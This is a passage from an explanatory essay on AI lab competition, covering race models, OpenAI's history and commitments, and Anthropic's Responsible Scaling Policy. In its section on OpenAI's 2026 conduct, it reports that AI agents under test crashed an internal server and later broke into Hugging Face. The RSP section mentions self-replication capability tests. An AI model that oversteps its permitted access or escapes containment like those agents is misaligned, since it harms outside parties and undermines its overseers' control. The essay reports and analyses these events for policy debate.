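# Can a safety-minded AI lab raise its competitors' standards by staying in the race?

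## The case for staying in the race and the case against

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the main American ones. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since trained much more capable models.

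Some of these companies resolve the apparent contradiction by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not any single company takes part. A company that worries about the dangers therefore does more good by competing than by standing aside, they say, because a leading company can raise its rivals' standards. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has made this argument central to its public case for existing. Amodei, its chief executive, hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's higher safety standard leads its rivals to raise theirs. Critics expect a "race to the bottom", in which companies lower their standards because a rival has done so.

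Staying in the race could raise competitors' standards for some practices and lower them for others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but his claim concerns the net effect. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that if Anthropic acted well, the overall risk from AI would be lower than in a world without the company. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, which is a large part of why the argument has gone on so long.

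The phrase "race to the top" causes some confusion. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) took it to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Bau admires Anthropic but found this rationale a little odd, even convenient. Amodei says he means setting an example and letting something like market pressure move other labs to follow it, and he denies that he means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

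### How a careful lab might pull its rivals up

The simplest way for a safety-minded lab to raise its competitors' standards is to show that a safeguard is commercially viable. A company that does not want a safeguard can say that it costs too much or drives customers away, and outsiders cannot easily prove otherwise. That objection is weaker once a direct competitor uses the safeguard and still sells its models. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially. He adds that other companies can adopt safety techniques Anthropic has published without having to invent them. But demonstration works only for safeguards that turn out to be cheap. If a lab adopts an expensive one and visibly suffers for it, its rivals learn that the safeguard hurts business.

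A lab can also influence its competitors through recruitment. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose among employers, so their reasons for choosing matter. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts, he says, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few candidates have done this, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

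The mechanism is plausible, since a lab that loses a candidate it wanted can learn why. But the account comes from Amodei, who has a stake in it, and he names no practice, company or date, so outsiders cannot check whether any rival changed what it did. A rival that became "interested" might have adopted a new policy or just added a line to a job advertisement. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic also have reason to praise what Anthropic is proud of, and the companies that lost them may then overrate how much X matters to researchers in general. That would strengthen the effect for a while, but the effect would rest partly on a misjudgment.

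Lawmakers are the third audience. They seldom know which requirements are workable, and a lab can show them one that it already follows. The obvious candidate is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. It is a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. New York's RAISE Act shows what a safety framework looks like as law. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, its sponsor, the state legislator Alex Bores, argued for requiring companies that spend over $100 million on training the most capable models to publish a safety plan, follow it and disclose critical safety incidents. He compared the act with New York's data security rules, under which the attorney general can sue companies that fall below a minimum standard. If a lab's voluntary practice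 becomes the template for a law, its influence extends to companies that would otherwise ignore a competitor's example.

A leading lab also gets a voice in negotiations. Five AI developers and Nvidia, which makes their chips, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. A safety organisation without a frontier model can give advice, but it can't offer to slow its own development in exchange for a competitor doing the same. A voice in negotiations matters because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on among themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are legally difficult and will need government support.

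If any of these channels works well enough, it creates an industry norm, which is a practice that most competing companies follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not a law requires it.

### How competition might pull the careful lab down

Staying in the race limits how cautious a lab can be. Safeguards take time, staff and computing power, and chips used for safety research can't serve customers or train stronger models at the same time. A lab that tests for longer releases later, and its customers may settle with a rival in the meantime. Training a frontier model also costs so much that labs depend on outside investors who expect growth. A lab that loses sales through caution may struggle to pay for the computing its next model needs. It then falls behind the leading labs, and its example carries less weight.

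The limit applies most strongly to unilateral commitments, which a company makes regardless of what its rivals do. One was the pause pledge in early versions of the RSP, under which Anthropic would stop training or deployment if the required safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. In September 2026 it made another unilateral commitment, to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's and report independently on its safety practice.

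One more strong competitor also gives every other company another rival to beat. Amodei concedes that although the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a note that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for leading. If a lab can stay slightly behind, accelerate the field less, and still keep much of its influence, it needs a reason beyond influence to compete for first place.

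Another objection is that a safety-minded lab makes building AI look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate between two commentators on AI safety, Liron Shapira and Rob Miles. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but he accused the company of "tractability washing", or making the safety problem look solvable. He said, "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he too would have preferred that nobody was working towards superintelligence. Shapira's charge is hard to test, because an investor, recruit or minister who is reassured that serious people are in charge leaves no record of it.

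Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, makes a narrower argument. He called the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Adler agrees that competition improves some kinds of safety. When a chatbot proves unreliable, its users complain and the company hurries to fix it, and once one company has found a fix, its competitors come under pressure to find one too. But customers reward only the safety they notice. They don't notice a lab's defences against theft of its models or its tests for whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt are not customers.

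Adler also argues that pressure to be safer does not guarantee that every company acts safely. He points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. When a single company can cause a disaster, the last to adopt a safeguard matters more than the first, so he wants a legal minimum for safety alongside competition.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, sees the same pressure but draws a happier conclusion. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the rush to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, which make models behave as their developers intend. He and Adler can both be right about a good deal. A model that ignores instructions sells badly, so labs have a commercial reason to fix that problem, but they have much less commercial reason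 to improve behaviour that no customer will ever see. Amodei's recruiting channel partly answers Adler's objection, because a researcher choosing an employer knows far more about a lab's internal practice than a subscriber does. How far it answers the objection depends on whether researchers turn down good offers over practices with no commercial use.

### What formal models of the race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, is an early mathematical version of the pessimistic case. It models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's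 AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if the formula exceeds 1. When there are more teams, everybody's safety falls, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by reducing safety.

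Knowledge of rivals makes things worse. When every team can see every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If Δ is that lead, the winner chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. A team with a comfortable lead can afford precautions, while a team with a rival close behind cannot. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have no close rival to react to. Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives the following chances of disaster:

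| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning the race. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

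Under the formula for the visible race, a safety-minded newcomer can raise the chance of disaster even if it never wins. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead of the nearest team, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a strong new lab closes to within 0.3, the leader's safety drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 70%. However, the model can't test whether a careful lab would raise its competitors' standards, because all its teams want the same things to the same degree and there are no recruits, customers or lawmakers to persuade. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could lower the danger by reducing enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing technology or merging.

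A lab that thinks its rivals reckless starts with plenty of enmity. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, put that belief into a race between two players in which the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost of a catastrophe, and π the chance that a player's AI turns out safe. The advantage of going first over going second is then

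π(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × [π(self) − π(rival)]

If the two players are equally safe, the last term is zero. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect who goes first, because both players suffer it whoever causes it. If a player believes it is the safer one, the last term is positive, and Tan calls it the saviour premium. The more that player fears catastrophe, the larger the premium and the stronger its motive to hurry. With invented figures, a player whose AI is 80% likely to be safe and who faces a cost of 10 deploys, without the premium, once the prize is worth 12.5. If the same player believes that its rival's AI is only 70% likely to be safe and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50, it deploys once the prize is worth 6.25.

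A player that really is safer is right to count this term, because its going first lowers the risk at that moment. The problem arises when several players count it, since at most one of them can be the safest. Tan lists Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have each justified racing by saying they are more careful than their rivals.

Newer models give more detailed but conflicting accounts of how one lab's restraint affects the others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. They find that more firms mean more speed and less safety, much as in the older model, but that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This race to the top arises from self-interest alone, with no role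 for recruits or customers, but it depends on competitors believing the commitment.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. Each lab in Gan's model gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of winning the commercial prize, but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. With three labs, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require under a common rule. In an illustrative calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumed the 75%, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

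In Gan's model, whether a small act of restraint by one lab slows its rivals or speeds them up depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps if it loses and the world survives. Starting from a level race among *N* labs, rivals slow down if that ratio exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), and otherwise they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Larger acts of restraint do slow rivals in the three-lab calibration, but only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same rule binding every lab. The condition for rivals to slow down is therefore easiest to meet with two labs, but the actual race has more than two.

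Gan also calculates what a race to the top would achieve if it succeeded. If a careful lab's example led all three labs to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It falls no further partly because the labs respond to the added safety by going faster, raising capability research from half of their computing power to all that remains. If the labs slowed down together, with the same share devoted to safety, the chance would be about 4%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of disaster. In its model, all-out racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research progresses almost as fast as capabilities possibly could. The model also allows a better outcome, in which two evenly matched firms both pause as long as capabilities have not run too far ahead of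 safety. In these models, persuading rivals to slow down matters more than persuading them to adopt a safeguard.

Delaying a release may be in a lab's own interest. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a strong first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy too early, but that a firm may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experience at the rival's expense.

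These players all calculate, but actual people may react to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this by having participants choose between safe and unsafe development as the race went on, and found that falling behind pushed them toward unsafe development. If companies behave like those participants, a careful lab is most likely to lower its standard when caution has already put it behind.

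### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and they serve to keep apart claims that people often run together. A careless lab working alone carries a 20% risk of disaster. A careful lab, whose own AI would carry an 8% risk, joins the race and finishes first 40% of the time. Only the winner's AI matters, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Let *r* be the risk, in percentage points, that racing adds to the careless lab, and *i* the risk that the careful lab's influence removes from it. Then

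total risk = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (20 + *r* − *i*) = 15.2 + 0.6 × (*r* − *i*)

The total stays below 20% as long as *r* − *i* is below 8 points. So joining can reduce the total danger even if the careful lab makes its rival somewhat more dangerous.

If *r* and *i* are both zero, the careful lab has no effect on its rival. The total is still 15.2%, because in two races out of five a safer builder has taken the place of a more dangerous one. A lab could be right that it would build AI more safely but wrong that it changes its rivals, and evidence for one claim does not support the other.

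Competition may also raise the careful lab's own risk. If that risk rises from 8% to 16%, the margin for *r* − *i* shrinks from 8 points to about 2.7. The margin also depends on the lab's chance of winning. If the lab keeps its risk at 8% but has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing first, the margin is about 1.3 points, and almost any acceleration of its rival would use that up.

Much depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI matters. Suppose instead that both labs finish and that either AI can independently cause a disaster. With *r* and *i* at zero, the risk is then 1 − 0.92 × 0.80, or 26.4%, compared with 20% from the careless lab alone. To break even, the careful lab would have to reduce its rival's risk from 20% to about 13%. Gan makes this second assumption, that a catastrophe can start at any lab. The winner-only assumption fits a world where one company's breakthrough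 ends the race. If several labs stay near the front for years, building more safely is not enough, and the case for joining has to rest on influence.

Critics dispute the 20% too, because it depends on the assumption that the careless lab goes ahead whatever the careful one does. The same assumption underlies the replacement excuse, the reasoning that an act does no harm if someone else would otherwise do it. Some argue that if a large lab shut down for fear of catastrophe, it would shock its competitors' employees and the public, and the true risk of staying out would be lower than 20%. Others reject comparing the risks at all. They hold that nobody may help build something that might kill everyone, however the odds compare, just as nobody may take part in a murder even if another killer would take their place. Defenders reply that with stakes this high, refusing to compare outcomes is also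 a choice with consequences.

### Four questions for every case

Nobody has measured *r* or *i* for a real company, but there are many cases of a careful party that stayed in a doubtful enterprise to improve it. They come from AI companies, older industries, laboratory experiments and the careers of individual employees. Four questions apply to each case.

1. What did the careful party give up? Cheap restraint is weak evidence of a higher standard. Bau contrasts OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when he thought it had nothing at stake, with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release when it had a great deal of revenue to gain.

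2. Did rivals change? A change in what they do counts for more than an announcement, and a safeguard that they adopt while speeding up counts for less than it seems to.

3. What else could explain the change? Rivals may have responded to a new law, a public scandal or their own customers, or may have been heading the same way already. A company's account of its own influence, Anthropic's included, is a claim to check against these alternatives.

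4. Did the careful party's own standard move? In the worked example, a slide from 8% to 16% used up two thirds of the margin. Such a slide can happen without anybody deciding on it, because each concession protects the position from which the party hopes to do good later. James Thomson, who served in the American government during the Vietnam War, described officials who stayed silent now in order to keep their influence for later, and he called this the effectiveness trap.

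## OpenAI, founded as a safer alternative to Google

OpenAI's founders made this argument about Google years before Anthropic existed. In 2014, Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab that aimed to build AGI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

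The email became public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects messages from the court filings and others that OpenAI published in its defence. The two sides of the lawsuit picked these messages, so there are probably gaps. In them, the founders write a great deal about how to beat DeepMind and very little about whether AI really was unstoppable.

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and said the project would aggressively support regulation. A month later he called safety a "first-class requirement". He also suggested waiting to release a letter on regulation until the lab was under way. By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would enter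 the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company.

OpenAI was in a bidding war for staff before it had announced itself. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk wanted to pay new recruits even more because he thought OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind". He also thought a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, a view that Armstrong and colleagues would count as enmity.

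Openness was another founding principle, but OpenAI's leaders were less committed to it in private than in public. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

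### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

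The promise directly addresses the racing problem, since a merger removes a competitor. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. Its leaders would have to conclude that another lab shared their values, was ahead of them and would more likely than not succeed within two years, and they would have to do so just when they had the most to lose by giving up. Tan found that several leaders think themselves the most careful in the field, and such leaders may never find a rival that qualifies. The promise also doesn't apply if OpenAI is in front.

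OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI cited the promise as one way its structure guarded against racing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, was still asking the company to confirm that it stood by the promise and to describe any preparation for carrying it out.

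People disagree about whether the promise still holds. The five principles in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) omit it, though Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's new for-profit company to publish it as the principles by which it will pursue its mission. Publishing the charter does not oblige the company to stop competing, however. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

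### Why a nonprofit went looking for billions

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they were short of computing power. Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so hardware speed determined which breakthroughs were possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had around 100,000 graphics chips. He wrote that OpenAI would need large amounts of capital to build safe AGI. According to Brockman, Musk said that summer that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

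The founders then fell out over who would control a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control, which he said he would soon give up. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his plan gave him a path to one. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shareholders, but the two admitted that they had failed to object earlier partly because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

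Musk broke off the talks and left the board in February 2018. Shortly before he left, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to him that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. If OpenAI kept publishing its research anyway, Karpathy wrote, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at scale. This is a serious objection to staying in a race as a weak competitor. Karpathy's preferred solution was for Tesla to fund OpenAI. In December 2018 Musk said that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

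In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI said it had earlier held back from becoming a for-profit because it feared giving up its mission, and described a company that would focus on new technology, "not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2016, when Microsoft offered cheap computing if OpenAI would promote its cloud service, Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand. By 2019 OpenAI needed a much larger partnership and was less able to be selective.

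Altman testified in 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. The emails mostly support him, if one assumes that OpenAI had to compete with Google. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever believed that donations could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman could see a definite path only to tens of millions. Either sum would have paid for a substantial safety laboratory, but not a rival to Google. OpenAI needed billions because it had decided that, in the charter's words, it "must be on the cutting edge" and that advocating policy and safety would not be enough.

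The new structure did not keep OpenAI together. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that seven former OpenAI leaders helped found Anthropic. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google, and each new group of dissenters can make the same argument for starting a safer lab. Each group that does so adds another team to the race.

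### ChatGPT and the model Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had shown in 2021 but not opened to the general public.

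OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it was the immediate reason that Google, the company OpenAI's founders had feared, began to move faster. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them [Google] dance".

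Anthropic held Claude back for most of 2022, so it did not start the commercial rush to release chatbots. If Claude would have had anything like ChatGPT's effect, the delay may have postponed that rush by some months, but only for as long as OpenAI chose to wait. It may even have shortened OpenAI's wait. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic and told their staff to launch one within weeks. If so, OpenAI acted on news of the model and did not follow Anthropic's example of holding it back.

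Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is a poor test of whether restraint can spread, because Anthropic held the model back quietly and rivals cannot copy a standard they haven't heard of. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Its standard for release therefore depended on what competitors had already done. That makes sense if the danger lies in pushing the frontier forward, but under such a standard one less cautious company can give all the others a reason to stop waiting.

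The delay probably did hurt Anthropic. ChatGPT became the product that people associated with AI, and Anthropic gave up whatever chance it had of reaching that position first. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treated the delay as a costly signal of Anthropic's seriousness about safety and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

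### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This promise was easier to measure than anything in OpenAI's charter, and no other frontier lab announced a comparable share.

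The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and that the company had 500 units two years later. The promised 20 units would then be only 4% of the total, so the promise would have become easier to keep as the company grew.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike also said publicly that his team had struggled for computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so safety research at the company did not end. But OpenAI had made the promise when it wanted to recruit safety researchers, and its competitors could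 see that it broke the promise without penalty.

### The present structure and the trial

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. A group of former employees argued in a court brief that shareholders would then push the company to race ahead when the charter required it to help a rival, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The judge declined to accept the brief, saying it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. OpenAI gave up part of the plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened.

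Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit appoints its directors and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

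These powers are considerable on paper, but almost the same people sit on both boards. Delaware required at least two directors to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By September 2026 there was still only one, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI has also removed its cap on profits. It had previously said that the cap kept it from chasing unlimited gains and deploying something catastrophically dangerous, so by its own reasoning it gave up a safeguard. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from the statement.

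Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). An antitrust question was still open. Musk told the court that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

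Kolter's testimony was more useful evidence about safety. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing real delays by a company under heavy competitive pressure, though the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 was less reassuring. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. Days later the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards. It has not said whether the safety committee knew about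 the earlier warnings.

### Did OpenAI start the race it feared?

One commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* argues that DeepMind had no real competition until Musk backed OpenAI, and that the founders intensified the race they feared. Much evidence supports this. OpenAI showed that language models improve greatly with scale, trained several of Anthropic's founders, brought Microsoft's money into the field, and released the product that alarmed Google.

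The usual reply is that others would have raced anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had far more chips than OpenAI. Also in 2017, the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Without OpenAI, someone else would probably have built a large commercial chatbot eventually.

LaMDA is better evidence for this reply than Anthropic's unreleased Claude, because Google developed LaMDA separately from OpenAI. Claude shows that a second lab had reached a similar point in 2022, but its builders included people who had developed OpenAI's earlier models, so it is weak evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI. LaMDA also complicates the founders' case for OpenAI as a safer alternative, because Google had the technology and was slower to release it, even if it had commercial reasons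 to wait, such as protecting its search business and its reputation.

The serious disagreement is about timing. If OpenAI brought the race forward by a year or two, the harm depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Altman defends early release by arguing that society has to experience each level of capability to adapt to it, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. ChatGPT did make politicians pay attention while the models were still fairly weak, but it also attracted money and competitors, which shortened the time before the models became strong. Nobody has a good estimate of how these two effects compare.

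OpenAI's defenders can also point to safety practices that spread to other labs. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on training AI from human preferences. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, and most large chatbots have since used some version of it. In 2023, OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, including tests by outside experts, and later that year it adopted a safety framework. Training from human preferences is the clearest of these successes, but it also makes chatbots much more pleasant to use, so its spread fits Adler's view that competition improves the kinds of safety that customers notice.

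### The four questions

OpenAI gave up less than its promises suggest. The cap affects investors only once they have made 100 times their investment, and the charter's promise requires nothing of OpenAI until it decides that a better rival is about to win. The delays that Kolter described were a real sacrifice, though we don't know how large. Anthropic's decision in 2022 is a clearer case of a lab giving up something valuable at the time.

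The best-documented change among OpenAI's rivals was Google's acceleration after ChatGPT. Google would probably have reacted in much the same way to a popular chatbot from any company, whatever its intentions, because its search business was at stake. Training from human preferences spread because it made for a better product. Neither change shows that a competitor raised its standards because OpenAI had higher ones.

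OpenAI's standards changed a lot, though not every change weakened them. Sutskever had expected to publish less as the technology grew more dangerous. Altman now calls the company's worry about releasing GPT-2 misplaced, and a lab that corrects an overestimate of danger has not necessarily become careless. OpenAI's decisions to drop the profit cap and the Superalignment promise are harder to explain this way, because its models were becoming more powerful at the time. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Musk complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad, but wrote that, given the capital OpenAI needed, "We saw no alternative to a structure change".

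## How Anthropic's safety policy spread to rivals and into law

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to publish a safety framework. By February 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published versions of their own, and by the end of that year California and New York had passed laws requiring such frameworks. No AI company has a stronger case for having raised its rivals' standards. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic, because an outside evaluator devised the idea and several governments asked for such frameworks.

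### How the 2023 policy worked

The RSP covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lab that trains a larger model can expect it to be better in general, but cannot predict when it will acquire a particular skill, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster. Anthropic therefore tied its safeguards to test results. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards were in place.

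Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1. The chatbots of 2023 were ASL-2, because the information they gave about weapons was too unreliable to be much use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completes half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

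Each level requires containment measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and deployment measures, which limit what users can do with it. If tests during training suggested that a model would soon be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, Anthropic would have to pause training until its security was good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It could then finish the model, but could release it only after expert testers had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

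In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' advanced AI. Otherwise, if a reckless rival released a dangerous model, every other company could claim that its own models added no risk. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to avoid this kind of "race to the bottom".

### Who designed the idea and who asked for it

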